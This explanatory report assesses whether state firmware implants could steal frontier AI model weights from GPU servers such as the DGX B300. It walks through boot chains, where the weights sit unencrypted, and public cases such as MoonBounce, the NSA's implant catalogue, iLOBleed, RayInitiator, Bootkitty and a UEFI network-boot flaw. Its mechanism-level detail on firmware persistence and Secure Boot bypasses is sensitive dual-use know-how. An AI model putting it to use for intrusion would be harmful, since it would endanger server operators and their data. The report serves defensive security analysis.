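# Whether state firmware implants threaten the GPU servers that hold frontier model weights

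## What a GPU server contains and where the weights are

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device's own chips, that starts the device and manages its hardware. A firmware implant is malicious code that an attacker places there so that it survives reboots and a reinstallation of the operating system. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. In a study of how to prevent weight theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) concluded that a thief who had copied the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

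Most of the state firmware implants on public record target Windows desktops and laptops. The weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) are stored on Linux servers with many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic). To steal weights through firmware, a state would have to get code into some part of such a server, run it, reach the weights in readable form and get them out of the data centre. How hard each step is depends a good deal on how the server is built.

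### From power-on to a loaded model

One example of a GPU server is the DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells as a complete system. It weighs 168 kg, draws 14.5 kW and holds eight GPUs. Its main computer, called the host, has two Intel Xeon processors with their own memory and runs a version of Ubuntu Linux. The same box also contains many smaller computers.

The baseboard management controller (BMC), one of those smaller computers, starts first, while the host is still off. It sits on the server board and has its own network port for remote administration. On the DGX B300, the power button flashes once a second to show this state, and if fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, only the BMC is available. According to NVIDIA's user guide for the server, an administrator can use the BMC to switch the host on and off, use its screen and keyboard remotely, attach a remote disk image as a local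 drive, change the boot order and update firmware.

When the host powers on, its processors run the UEFI firmware, which NVIDIA calls the SBIOS. UEFI initialises the memory, finds the cards and drives, and looks on the first device in the boot order for a boot loader, which starts the operating system. That device can be a local drive, a server on the network or a disk image attached through the BMC. If Secure Boot is on, UEFI runs only boot software that carries an accepted signature. The release notes in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers the preceding model, include a new Microsoft key among the server's Secure Boot keys. Microsoft, whose signatures also govern what boots on ordinary PCs, therefore has some control over what these Linux servers accept.

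GRUB, a standard Linux boot loader, then loads the Linux kernel, which loads the GPU driver. The GPUs then go through their own boot process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the H100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The researchers, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver and watching what passed to the closed ones. In outline, their account is that a small security processor inside the GPU starts early and goes through a secure boot. The Linux driver sends it several firmware images, and the security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on them. It then launches the main image on another internal processor, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources.

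Part of a GPU's firmware (the VBIOS) is stored in flash memory on the GPU board, and the host sends another part each time the driver loads. An attacker who tampered with the driver's copy would have to defeat the signature check, and would still lose that foothold when someone wiped the disk.

With the driver running, the model-serving software reserves GPU memory and copies the weights into it.

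### The parts that run their own firmware

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 kinds of firmware in this server. A sample inventory in the user guide lists 66 items, presumably because the server has two or eight of many parts. The table below groups this firmware. Its last column is an inference from the server's layout, and some answers could differ depending on how an operator sets up the server.

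| Part with its own firmware | What it does | Do weights pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host BMC | Remote power, console, boot settings, firmware updates | No, but it controls the host that handles them |
| UEFI | Starts the host | No, but it runs before Linux and can affect what loads |
| External roots of trust | Check the firmware of other parts before it runs | No |
| Programmable logic chips | Board-level control, such as the order in which parts receive power | No |
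| TPM (a security chip) | Stores keys and records of what booted | No, though it may hold keys to the drives |
| PCIe switches | Connect the host to cards and drives | Possibly, depending on what sits behind them |
| Solid-state drives | Hold the operating system and cached data | Yes, if the operator caches weights locally |
| BlueField-3 data processing units | Connect to the storage and management networks | Yes, if weights come from network storage |
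| ConnectX-8 network cards | Connect the GPUs to other servers | Yes, if servers pass weights to each other |
| Intel network chip | Ordinary network connection for the host | Not normally |
| GPUs | Do the arithmetic | Yes, and they hold the weights while the model runs |
| GPU-tray management controller (HMC) | Manages the tray that carries the GPUs | No |
| NVSwitch chips | Carry data among the eight GPUs | Sometimes; mostly they carry intermediate results |
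| Power supplies | Supply power | No |

A data processing unit (DPU) such as the BlueField-3 is nearly a second server on a card, with its own Arm processor cores, operating system and BMC (NVIDIA, 2026). An operator can also run it as a plain network card, as NVIDIA does in its reference deployment for the DGX B200. In that deployment, pairs of these cards carry the storage and management traffic, and the server's BMC is on a separate network.

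Other makers' servers have much the same contents. A comparable Cisco server has Cisco's BMC firmware, but it runs Ubuntu and the NVIDIA driver and has ConnectX-8 cards. Attackers might therefore be able to use the same network card implant in several brands of server. A BMC implant would be more likely to need changes between brands, though less so where two makers buy their BMC firmware from the same supplier.

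### Where the weights are encrypted and where they are plain

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models ranged up to terabytes in size, and it expected them to grow. A model with a trillion parameters takes roughly 1 TB at one byte per parameter, or 2 TB at two bytes. The DGX B300's eight GPUs have 288 GB of memory each, or 2.3 TB together, so one server can hold a complete copy of a model that size. A model too large for that memory has to be spread over several servers, and an attacker inside one of them would find only part of the weights in its GPUs.

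The weights usually start as files on network storage. Even for a fairly modest level of security, RAND recommends encrypting the files, keeping the keys in a dedicated key management system and never sending weights over an unencrypted channel. The weights travel from storage through the BlueField-3 cards into the server, where the operator may keep a copy on eight local cache drives that hold 30.7 TB in total.

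Those cache drives encrypt everything they store, but a self-encrypting drive decrypts data for whichever machine it is in unless an administrator has set a key to lock it. The DGX software can lock data drives but not the drives that hold the operating system, according to NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives*. (Administrators can separately choose to encrypt the operating system's main file system at first boot.) NVIDIA's *Managing the DGX A100 Self-Encrypting Drives*, which covers an older server, adds that locking is off until someone enables it and that locked drives then unlock automatically after power-on. Locking therefore protects the data on a stolen drive but not against malicious software on the running host, because the drive returns decrypted data to any program with permission to read the file.

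If the operator has also encrypted the weight files, software on the host fetches the key and decrypts them. Either way, on an ordinary server the weights end up unencrypted in host memory. They may stay there for a while after loading, since Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory. The GPU fetches the weights by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without going through the processor. They are also unencrypted as they cross the PCIe link between host and GPU. The ConnectX-8 cards attach directly to the GPUs, so one server can send weights to another server's GPUs without the weights passing through either host's memory.

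In GPU memory the weights have to be plain, because the GPU cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Gu and colleagues treat this as a basic fact of GPU design, and it holds even with the strongest protection now on sale, which goes by the name of confidential computing. This is hardware isolation and encryption meant to keep data in use hidden from the machine's operator and from host software. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs it changes the path in several places:

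- The host processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with a key that the rest of the host cannot use.
- Software inside that virtual machine encrypts whatever it sends to disks and network cards.
- The GPU driver and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt what crosses the PCIe link.
- Inside the GPU the weights are still plain, and access rules in the hardware, rather than encryption, keep the host out.

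The threat model behind this design assumes an adversary who may control the host's boot firmware, its operating system and the BMC, and may even flash the GPU's VBIOS. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chips. But confidential computing works only if the operator turns it on, and it has lagged behind the needs of large models. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, their eight-GPU H100 machine could not yet use it across several GPUs at once.

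Without it, anyone who fully controls Linux on a running server can read the weights from host memory or have the driver copy them back from the GPU.

### Rack-scale systems and cloud providers' own designs

Not every frontier model runs on a server like the DGX B300. NVIDIA also sells rack-sized systems that behave almost like one very large server. According to NVIDIA, the DGX GB300 has 72 GPUs, 36 Grace processors, 18 BlueField-3 cards and nine switches that connect the GPUs. Grace is an Arm processor, so it cannot run machine code compiled for Intel or AMD processors, including UEFI implants compiled for them. The rack has 20 TB of GPU memory. NVIDIA lists 37 TB of "fast memory" in total, which includes the processors' memory, so about 17 TB is host memory that could also hold weights.

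A rack has more firmware than a single server. Its GPUs and processors sit in 18 compute trays, each of which is itself a server. Lenovo's instructions for a tray of this type show a second management controller for the GPU side, which administrators reach through the BMC. The switches are also computers. In the preceding GB200 generation, NVIDIA's switch manual lists a separate BMC, boot firmware, root of trust and operating system for each switch tray, and NVIDIA's firmware inventory for the rack includes the power shelves. However, each compute tray holds only about 1.1 TB of GPU memory, an eighteenth of the rack's total, so an implant confined to one tray may have access to less of a large model than an implant in a DGX B300 would.

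The largest cloud providers design much of the server themselves. Google runs models on its own accelerators, called TPUs, and puts its own security chip, Titan, in its servers. Amazon has the Trainium accelerator and the Nitro cards, which take networking, storage and management work off the host. These companies publish much less about individual components than NVIDIA does about a server it sells. That makes attacks harder for outsiders, who also cannot buy one of the machines to practise on, but it makes it harder for them to judge how well the firmware is defended too. Because a provider builds many thousands of near-identical servers, an attacker who does find a flaw could use it on many of them.

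### Running at boot, surviving a reinstall, reading data

Accounts of firmware attacks often run together three abilities that an attacker can have separately.

Running code at boot means running it before Linux has finished starting, early enough to tamper with whatever loads afterwards. An attacker can do this with a modified boot loader on the disk or a disk image attached through the BMC for a single boot. Neither survives if an administrator erases the drives and reinstalls from a clean source.

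An implant survives a reinstall only if it is stored somewhere the reinstall does not change. NVIDIA's procedure for wiping a DGX B300 boots the machine from an installation image and erases its solid-state drives, but leaves the firmware of the BMC, the network cards and the GPU boards unchanged. To security researchers, persistence means an attacker's ability to keep access through reboots, updates and clean-up, and some implants are more persistent than others. An implant in the UEFI flash survives a disk replacement, but a UEFI update may overwrite it unless the implant interferes with the update. Installing it is also hard because the DGX B300 rejects unsigned firmware images, so the attacker needs a valid signature, a flaw in the signature check or some other way to write to the chip.

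Reading data here means obtaining the weights unencrypted. An attacker with administrator rights on the running host may be able to do this without touching any firmware, while an implant in a power supply could survive every reinstall without ever reaching the weights. The weights don't pass through UEFI or the BMC, so an implant in either would have to take over Linux or find some other way into memory.

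### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much of this an attacker could do depends on who the attacker is, and most writing on weight security uses RAND's categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions of the five "operational capacity" classes. OC1 is an amateur with some security knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. It also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have less money but much better access. OC4 is about 100 people with a year, $10 million and the help of a state. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year. OC5, the top-tier state attacker, is about 1,000 people with expertise years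 ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Only the handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest fall into this class.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND worded the top level more cautiously, saying an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the frontier labs, has since begun to write the requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and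 colleagues, 2026), aims to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029.

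## What is known of state firmware implants, on PCs and on servers

RAND's top two classes of attacker have enough money and staff to build firmware implants, and at least a few states have built them. Most of what the public knows about these implants comes from antivirus companies, whose products run mainly on Windows PCs. For servers, the best evidence of what a state could do is leaked material from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that dates from 2008.

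### Implants in Windows PCs

| Implant | Year reported | Likely attacker | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | 2018 | APT28, a Russian state group | Government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe |
| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | Chinese-speaking, not firmly identified | Diplomats and NGO staff in Africa, Asia and Europe |
| MoonBounce | 2022 | APT41, a group that US officials link to China | One machine at a company in the transport business |
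| CosmicStrand | 2022 | Chinese-speaking, not identified | Private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia |

ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, reported LoJax, and its Russian competitor Kaspersky reported the other three. All four sit in the UEFI firmware and are designed to run malware in Windows whenever the PC starts.

Some of these attributions are much firmer than others. Several governments tie APT28 to Russian military intelligence, and US prosecutors have charged alleged members of APT41. Kaspersky based its attributions of MosaicRegressor and CosmicStrand largely on traces of the Chinese language in the malware and similarities to other code, which are better evidence of who wrote the implants than of who paid for them.

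### The NSA's server implants in 2008

The NSA had an internal catalogue of surveillance devices and malware that its hackers could order. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of it in December 2013, according to GlyphSignal's *ANT catalog*, an online summary. Most of the pages are dated 2008, and several describe implants for the BIOS, the predecessor of UEFI.

| Implant | Machines | Operating systems | How the NSA installed it |
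|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge 1850, 1950, 2850 and 2950 | Windows 2000, 2003 and XP | Remotely, or by intercepting the server |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant 380DL G5 | None named | By intercepting the server and adding hardware |
| GODSURGE | Dell PowerEdge 1950 and 2950 | None named | By adding hardware to a debugging port |
| SWAP | No particular model | Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris | Remotely, or by intercepting the machine |

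DEITYBOUNCE changed the server's BIOS and used System Management Mode, a processor mode reserved for firmware that the operating system cannot inspect. While Windows loaded, the implant dropped an installer for the NSA's spying software. Its purpose was to reinstall that software if someone removed it, and it did no spying itself. The page describing it, reprinted in Schneier's *DEITYBOUNCE* (2014), lists six BIOS versions that it worked with.

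IRONCHEF had a similar purpose but included added radio hardware. If an administrator removed the spying software, NSA operators could use that hardware to get into the server, find out why the software was missing and reinstall it from a listening post.

According to iTnews' *Dell, others named in NSA spying program*, GODSURGE relied on JTAG, a connection that engineers normally use to test a board's firmware. JTAG can also be used to rewrite the BIOS from scratch. The Register (2013) reported that GODSURGE's hardware used common parts that nobody could trace directly to the NSA.

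SWAP is the most relevant of these to GPU servers because it supported Linux. It combined a modified BIOS with code in a part of the hard drive normally hidden from the operating system, and it worked with EXT2 and EXT3, the usual Linux file systems of the time. The NSA marked SWAP and DEITYBOUNCE as released or deployed. So a state had a BIOS implant for Linux machines ten years before ESET reported LoJax.

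The catalogue also contains many implants for firewalls and routers. JETPLOW was stored in the firmware of Cisco's PIX and ASA firewalls and altered their operating system at each boot. The NSA described it as widely deployed. SCHOOLMONTANA did something similar to Juniper routers, which run a version of FreeBSD. It was designed to survive even if the card that held the operating system was replaced.

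Some of these implants needed regular maintenance. FEEDTROUGH, for Juniper firewalls, worked only with the operating system versions in its database, so the NSA had to add each newer version before the implant would work on it.

All of this evidence is old. The catalogue is strong evidence that the NSA wanted implants in servers and knew how to write them, but much weaker evidence that it could have got past signature checks like those on the DGX B300, because server makers widely adopted such checks only later.

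### iLOBleed

HPE calls the BMC in its ProLiant servers Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO. In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported an implant in the firmware of iLO 4, the version in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, and named it iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers hid in iLO firmware to survive reinstallation of the operating system. The victims were Iranian organisations. Security Affairs quotes Amnpardaz as believing that nobody had previously reported real-world malware in iLO firmware.

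The attackers had disguised iLOBleed as one of the firmware's own modules. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* describes how the implant also blocked updates to the iLO firmware. When an administrator tried to install one, it simulated a successful update, with the expected messages and log entries and the new version number in the web console.

iLOBleed's one visible fault was that it kept showing an old design of the iLO login page, which HPE had changed in later versions. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, a US company that sells firmware security products, reproduces an example of a page labelled version 2.55 that has the design of version 2.30. An administrator who knew what the real page looked like could therefore spot the infection by eye, at least until the attackers corrected the mistake.

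The attackers used iLOBleed to erase disks and set it to repeat the erasure at intervals, so that a server would lose its data again after an administrator had rebuilt it. Amnpardaz thought this was a blunder, because destroying data draws attention to malware that is expensive to make and otherwise hard to notice. Eclypsium points out that an attacker with the same control could have stolen data just as easily. That seems right for files on the server's disks, but nobody has reported that iLOBleed stole any.

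How the attackers first got into the controllers is unclear. They could have come through iLO's own network port, or from the server's operating system if they already had administrator rights there. Unplugging the iLO network cable would not have blocked the second route.

HPE's advisory on iLOBleed, which BugZero (2022) reprints, traces the implant to a vulnerability that HPE had disclosed and patched in 2017, and lists iLO 5 as unaffected. In the HPE support forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a representative of Amnpardaz objected that an update would not help a server that already carries the implant, because the implant fakes the update. The representative added that clean, fully updated servers were also at risk, because the older models let an attacker downgrade the firmware to a vulnerable version and infect it. Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5, can block downgrades,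 but only if an administrator turns the setting on.

Most of this is compatible with HPE's advisory, since HPE had fixed the flaw but many servers were still exposed. The two accounts differ about Gen10 servers. The Amnpardaz representative wrote that the attacks had affected firmware on some of these too, although the company had found the persistent implant only in iLO 4.

The evidence that a state was behind iLOBleed is weak. Amnpardaz named no attacker, but argued that a well-resourced group probably made it because malware like this is expensive. SecurityWeek adds that people suspect the United States and Israel of other cyberattacks on Iran. That raises the question of whether they were involved here, but it isn't evidence that they were.

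The cost of developing iLOBleed is also weaker evidence that a state made it than it may seem. By 2020 the iLO 4 flaw had been public for about three years. The history of BMC research in *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), by the security researcher HD Moore, includes a 2018 teardown of iLO 4 by three researchers and a toolbox for working with it. An attacker could have built on that work. States are also not the only ones who attack firmware. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, mentions HybridPetya, a copycat of the Petya malware that can compromise UEFI systems and that ESET found on a site where people share suspicious files. The choice of victims suggests that a state may well have made iLOBleed, but a capable private group could have done it too.

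### RayInitiator

A better-attributed implant was found on firewalls in 2025. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes malware on Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. NHS Digital's *Active campaign targeting vulnerabilities in Cisco VPN devices* attributes the attacks to the state-sponsored group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign that became public in 2024.

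These firewalls are very different from GPU servers but, like a DGX, they use GRUB to load a Linux kernel. RayInitiator is a modification to GRUB that the attackers wrote into the device. At each boot, it alters the kernel in memory and then places a small hook in the firewall's main program.

The hook waits for a message that looks like an ordinary VPN login and contains a second piece of malware, LINE VIPER. NCSC found that LINE VIPER could capture network traffic, record administrators' commands, let the attackers' devices bypass the VPN's login checks and suppress selected log messages. Each victim's copy had its own identifiers and encryption keys. RayInitiator survived reboots and firmware upgrades.

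The firewalls that NCSC examined had every available patch at the time of the investigation, but they lacked secure boot. Cisco released these models in 2012, and they do not check signatures on early boot software. Newer ASA models do check them, and NCSC saw RayInitiator only on models without secure boot.

RayInitiator closely resembles JETPLOW, which the NSA was using on older ASA firewalls 17 years earlier. RayInitiator is the clearest public case of a state-sponsored attacker tampering with a Linux kernel during boot on real targets. Doing the same to a DGX would be harder because Secure Boot, if it is on, should reject a modified GRUB. A clean reinstall would also remove the modified GRUB.

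### Reports from 2026

Reports from 2026 describe many weaknesses in server firmware but, as far as is publicly known, no new state implant. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) cites an October Ars Technica report of a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in boot firmware that most server makers use. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported that an exploit aimed at servers and data centres was already in circulation. An attacker might use such a flaw to install an implant, but the exploit's circulation is not evidence that anyone has done so.

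The evidence on BMCs looks similar. The timeline that Moore presented in August 2026 includes only one implant found in a BMC, iLOBleed. There may be others that nobody has described. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a serious BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave no further details, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, so the public doesn't know who the attackers were or what they left behind.

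None of the cases above involved a GPU cluster or model weights, and there seems to be no public case of a firmware implant that did.

### From a short list of finds to what states can do

More than a decade of research has turned up only one BMC implant, but this doesn't show that states rarely attack server firmware, or that they can't. The number of public cases depends on both how many implants attackers have installed and how likely each one is to come to light. One public case suggests about two implants in total if half of all BMC implants eventually become public, but about a hundred if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows the true rate, but there are good reasons to think that it is low for servers.

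One reason is that few people look. Kaspersky found MosaicRegressor and MoonBounce with a firmware scanner in its antivirus products, which run on large numbers of Windows PCs. BMCs have had nothing comparable. Ordinary security software runs on the host and cannot inspect the controller, and companies often leave BMC firmware to hardware teams rather than to the people who watch for intrusions (InfoQ, 2026). In January 2022 the Amnpardaz representative wrote that there was no way to verify a server's firmware. The company soon released a free scanner for iLO (Padvish, *What is iLO?*), but it covers only one maker's controllers.

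Many owners don't keep this firmware up to date. Eclypsium counted 7,799 iLO controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, of which 5,126 ran iLO 4 and 2,322 ran the even older iLO 3. Hulshof reports in *DIVD-2021-00039* that Dutch volunteers also scanned for exposed controllers and twice warned the owners. Such scans find controllers that might be vulnerable, but they would not reveal a well-hidden implant.

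The public learned of the NSA's server implants from a leak, about five years after the NSA wrote the pages describing them, and nobody appears to have reported finding one on a victim's machine. Amnpardaz found iLOBleed when the implant's operators were destroying disks. Cisco and British and American agencies uncovered RayInitiator in a joint investigation. Defenders would have fewer reasons to look for an implant that did nothing but quietly copy files.

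Published research is another sign that the implants found so far lag behind what is possible. In *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 conference paper, Nico Waisman and Matias Soler showed how an attacker could hide in a BMC and survive firmware updates. That was two years before the first iLOBleed incidents and three years before they became public. States with large budgets may have worked out how to do this earlier, though there is no public evidence either way.

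A low detection rate makes a short list of known implants weak evidence against hidden ones, but it isn't evidence that there are many. States may also have little need for server implants if easier methods get them the same data, in which case the list would be short even with good detection.

Among the known targets, iLO 4 has no hardware root of trust, and the firewalls with RayInitiator had no secure boot. This may be because signature checks work and push attackers towards older machines, or because implants that defeat the checks exist but are even harder to find. RayInitiator is modest evidence for the first explanation, because newer ASA models were on the market and NCSC saw the implant only on the old ones. However, attackers still have many flaws to exploit. Binarly, which has a collection of 80,000 UEFI images, found at least one high-severity vulnerability in 98% of the firmware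 released in 2025, although the average number per image is falling.

The NSA's catalogue also suggests that an implant that works on one server will not necessarily work on another. DEITYBOUNCE worked with four Dell models and six BIOS versions, and FEEDTROUGH needed new entries as Juniper released new software. A state that wanted a lasting implant in a GPU server would probably have to adapt it to that model and then keep up with the operator's updates. An agency with a thousand people could do this for a target it cared about, but it would be a substantial burden for a smaller agency.

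The lack of a public case involving GPU clusters is only weak evidence that there are no implants in them. If states had put implants in 20 clusters, and each had a 1% chance of having become public by now, there would be about an 82% chance that none had. If each had a 50% chance, there would be a 97% chance of at least one public case from just five implants. These rates are only illustrations, but the lower one may be closer to the truth, partly because frontier weights have been worth stealing for only a few years. Kaspersky reported CosmicStrand in 2022, about six years after it seems to have come into use.

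The largest cloud providers probably inspect their firmware more closely than the owners of the servers infected with iLOBleed did. If they routinely published what they found, the lack of reported implants would be stronger evidence that their servers have none. But a company that discovered a state implant near its customers' models would have commercial reasons to keep it secret, and a government might ask it to.

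## Whether a UEFI implant made for Windows PCs works on a Linux server

LoJax, MosaicRegressor, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand would almost certainly not work on a Linux server, even if someone wrote them into its firmware. Their early stages use UEFI features found on nearly every machine, but their later stages need Windows. A state would have to rewrite the later stages for Linux and adapt the early ones to the server's firmware. The most capable states could do this, and students in South Korea had written crude boot malware for Linux by 2024.

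### How MoonBounce gets from the firmware into Windows

According to Kaspersky's 2022 analysis, MoonBounce is a modification of the DXE core, the part of UEFI that loads the firmware's drivers and provides services to the boot loader. From there it uses hooks to take over one boot component after another. A hook alters a function so that any call to it runs the attacker's code. MoonBounce works entirely in memory and leaves no file on the disk.

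The right-hand column of this table is an inference from how Linux boots.

| What MoonBounce does | Tied to Windows? | On a Linux server |
|---|---|---|
| Runs as part of the DXE core when the machine starts | No | Works the same way, but the attackers would have to rebuild it for the server's firmware |
| Hooks services that UEFI offers to boot loaders | No | GRUB and the Linux kernel call UEFI services too |
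| Waits until the operating system is about to take over from UEFI, then alters the Windows loader in memory | Partly | Linux gives UEFI the same signal, but the code in memory at that moment is different |
| Hooks a function in the Windows kernel | Yes | Needs a suitable place in one particular Linux kernel |
| Puts a malicious driver into kernel memory | Yes | Linux drivers have a different format and call different functions |
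| Injects malware into a Windows system process, which downloads more code from the internet | Yes | Needs a Linux program, and a server that can reach the attacker |

On a Linux server, MoonBounce would look for Windows code that isn't there. It would then probably do nothing, though a carelessly written implant could crash the machine.

Even the early stages may not work on every UEFI machine, because each maker's firmware is different. Kaspersky found CosmicStrand, which also works through a series of hooks, only in firmware for Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards that seemed to use the same Intel chipset.

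LoJax and MosaicRegressor use a simpler method. Before Windows starts, they write a Windows program onto the disk from the firmware, and Windows later runs it. A Linux version would need to support Linux file systems, which the NSA's SWAP could already do in 2008. This method does not work if the server keeps no operating system on its drives. If the operator has encrypted the operating system's files, the firmware cannot plant a working program among them until the disk is unlocked.

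### Signature checks and kernel builds on Linux

With Secure Boot on, an ordinary Ubuntu server goes through a series of signature checks:

- UEFI checks shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft has signed and that contains the Linux distributor's own key.
- Shim checks GRUB with that key.
- GRUB has shim check the Linux kernel in the same way.
- The kernel checks each module (a driver or other add-on) before loading it. On a GPU server this includes NVIDIA's driver, so either the distributor has to sign that driver or the operator has to add a key of its own.

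Ubuntu's kernel also enters lockdown mode when Secure Boot is on. Lockdown prevents even an administrator from loading unsigned modules or writing to the kernel's memory.

On a standard Ubuntu installation, no signature covers the initial RAM disk, a small set of files that the kernel uses early in the boot. An attacker with administrator rights can tamper with it and regain control at each boot, although a clean reinstall removes the change. If an operator signs its own kernel modules and keeps the private key on the server, the same attacker can sign modules too.

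These checks are a real obstacle to an attacker who can change only the disk's contents. They are much less effective against an implant already in the UEFI flash, because UEFI performs the first check and the implant can skip it. The implant can also let every check succeed and then alter the kernel in memory, much as MoonBounce does with Windows. A separate chip that checks the UEFI flash before the host starts can stop such an implant.

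The variety of Linux kernels causes such an implant more trouble. Microsoft compiles Windows for everyone, so an implant that recognises a few versions works on many PCs. Each Linux distributor compiles its own kernels, Ubuntu releases new builds every few weeks, and a large AI company may compile its own. The same function can have different machine code and a different location in each build. The kernel is also compressed until it boots, when it unpacks itself, normally to a random location in memory. An implant that relies on fixed positions can therefore stop working after a routine update.

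But this variety protects Linux users in general better than it protects any one company. A cluster usually runs the same system image on hundreds or thousands of servers, so a state that wants one company's weights has to match only one kernel at a time. If it already has access to the company's network, it may be able to copy the image and test the implant against it on its own machines. It would still have to keep up with updates, as the NSA did with FEEDTROUGH.

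Many clusters have each server load a fresh Linux image over the network when it boots. This removes anything an attacker left in the previous copy of Linux, but not a UEFI implant, because the infected firmware fetches and starts the fresh image.

### Bootkitty

In November 2024 ESET described Bootkitty, the first publicly known UEFI bootkit for Linux. A bootkit is malware that takes control while a machine boots. Bootkitty is a file on the disk's boot partition rather than code in the flash chip, so wiping the disk removes it.

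ESET found it after somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Students in Best of the Best, a South Korean training programme for security specialists, had made it. They said they wanted to raise awareness of the risk, and that samples had become public before a planned conference talk.

Bootkitty altered code in memory, first in the UEFI functions that verify signatures, then in GRUB's own checks, and finally in the kernel, so that Linux would accept unsigned modules. It also made the first program that Linux starts load files of the attacker's choosing. ESET did not have those files, so their purpose is unknown.

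The students had written the implant around code patterns and fixed positions from a few versions of Ubuntu. It didn't check which kernel it was altering, so it could easily crash a machine running another version. The students had also signed it with their own certificate, so Secure Boot, if turned on, would block it unless someone had first made the server trust that certificate.

Binarly soon found that the students had worked on that problem too. A related file exploited LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in how UEFI firmware reads the manufacturer's logo image, to add the students' certificate on some unpatched machines.

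Bootkitty is weak evidence about what states have deployed, but fairly strong evidence about how hard it is to build a UEFI bootkit for Linux. If students could get a prototype to work on a few Ubuntu versions, a state agency with a hundred people and a year could presumably build a more reliable one. Bootkitty doesn't solve the separate problem of getting the bootkit into the flash of a server with a hardware root of trust.

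Nobody appears to have reported a UEFI bootkit in a real attack on Linux servers since. The nearest case is RayInitiator, which altered GRUB on firewalls that had no secure boot. What researchers have kept finding is ways around Secure Boot, which is the part a disk-based bootkit most needs:

- In 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, reported that fully patched machines still accepted several old, vulnerable versions of shim. Nobody had added them to Microsoft's list of revoked boot software. ESET had identified them, and one came from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2.
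- A separate flaw, in how some firmware handles the UEFI Shell (a command line that runs before the operating system), also allows a bypass. CERT/CC lists Cisco's UCS servers as affected by a variation of it. Gigabyte, which also makes servers, traced its own case to a logic error in firmware from AMI, a major supplier.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2025-2296* describes a flaw in which the firmware rejected an unsigned kernel and then loaded it anyway by an older route. An attacker needs high privileges to exploit it, and it concerns a way of starting Linux without a boot loader that is mainly of use in virtual machines.

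### CVE-2026-97631

The most serious recent flaw for servers is CVE-2026-97631. It is in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers base their UEFI firmware. The TianoCore project, which maintains EDK II, published an advisory on 22 October 2026 and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale.

The faulty code is in the driver for PXE, the usual way a machine loads its operating system from a network server. The driver copies certain network error messages into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking their length. According to *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026), an attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting over the network. An oversized message reliably crashes the boot, but to run code, the attacker also has to know the machine's firmware build.

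Code that gets in this way runs before the operating system and before Secure Boot has checked it. In a lab, Google's researchers used the flaw to disable the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine then booted an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled. Baran (2026), in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers to Pre-Boot Code*, notes that the attacker's code also runs before measured boot, which records what the machine loads. That record may therefore be unreliable too.

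#### How old the flaw is and who found it

Press accounts give the flaw's age as either 16 or 18 years. According to The Hacker News, which used the lower figure in October, the 16 years count from November 2010, when the mistake entered the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. Google and Anthropic traced the same faulty calculation back to April 2008, so 18 years is the better figure.

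Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it independently in early September with an unreleased Claude model. The model worked from the source code alone and wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers verified before sending it to the maintainers.

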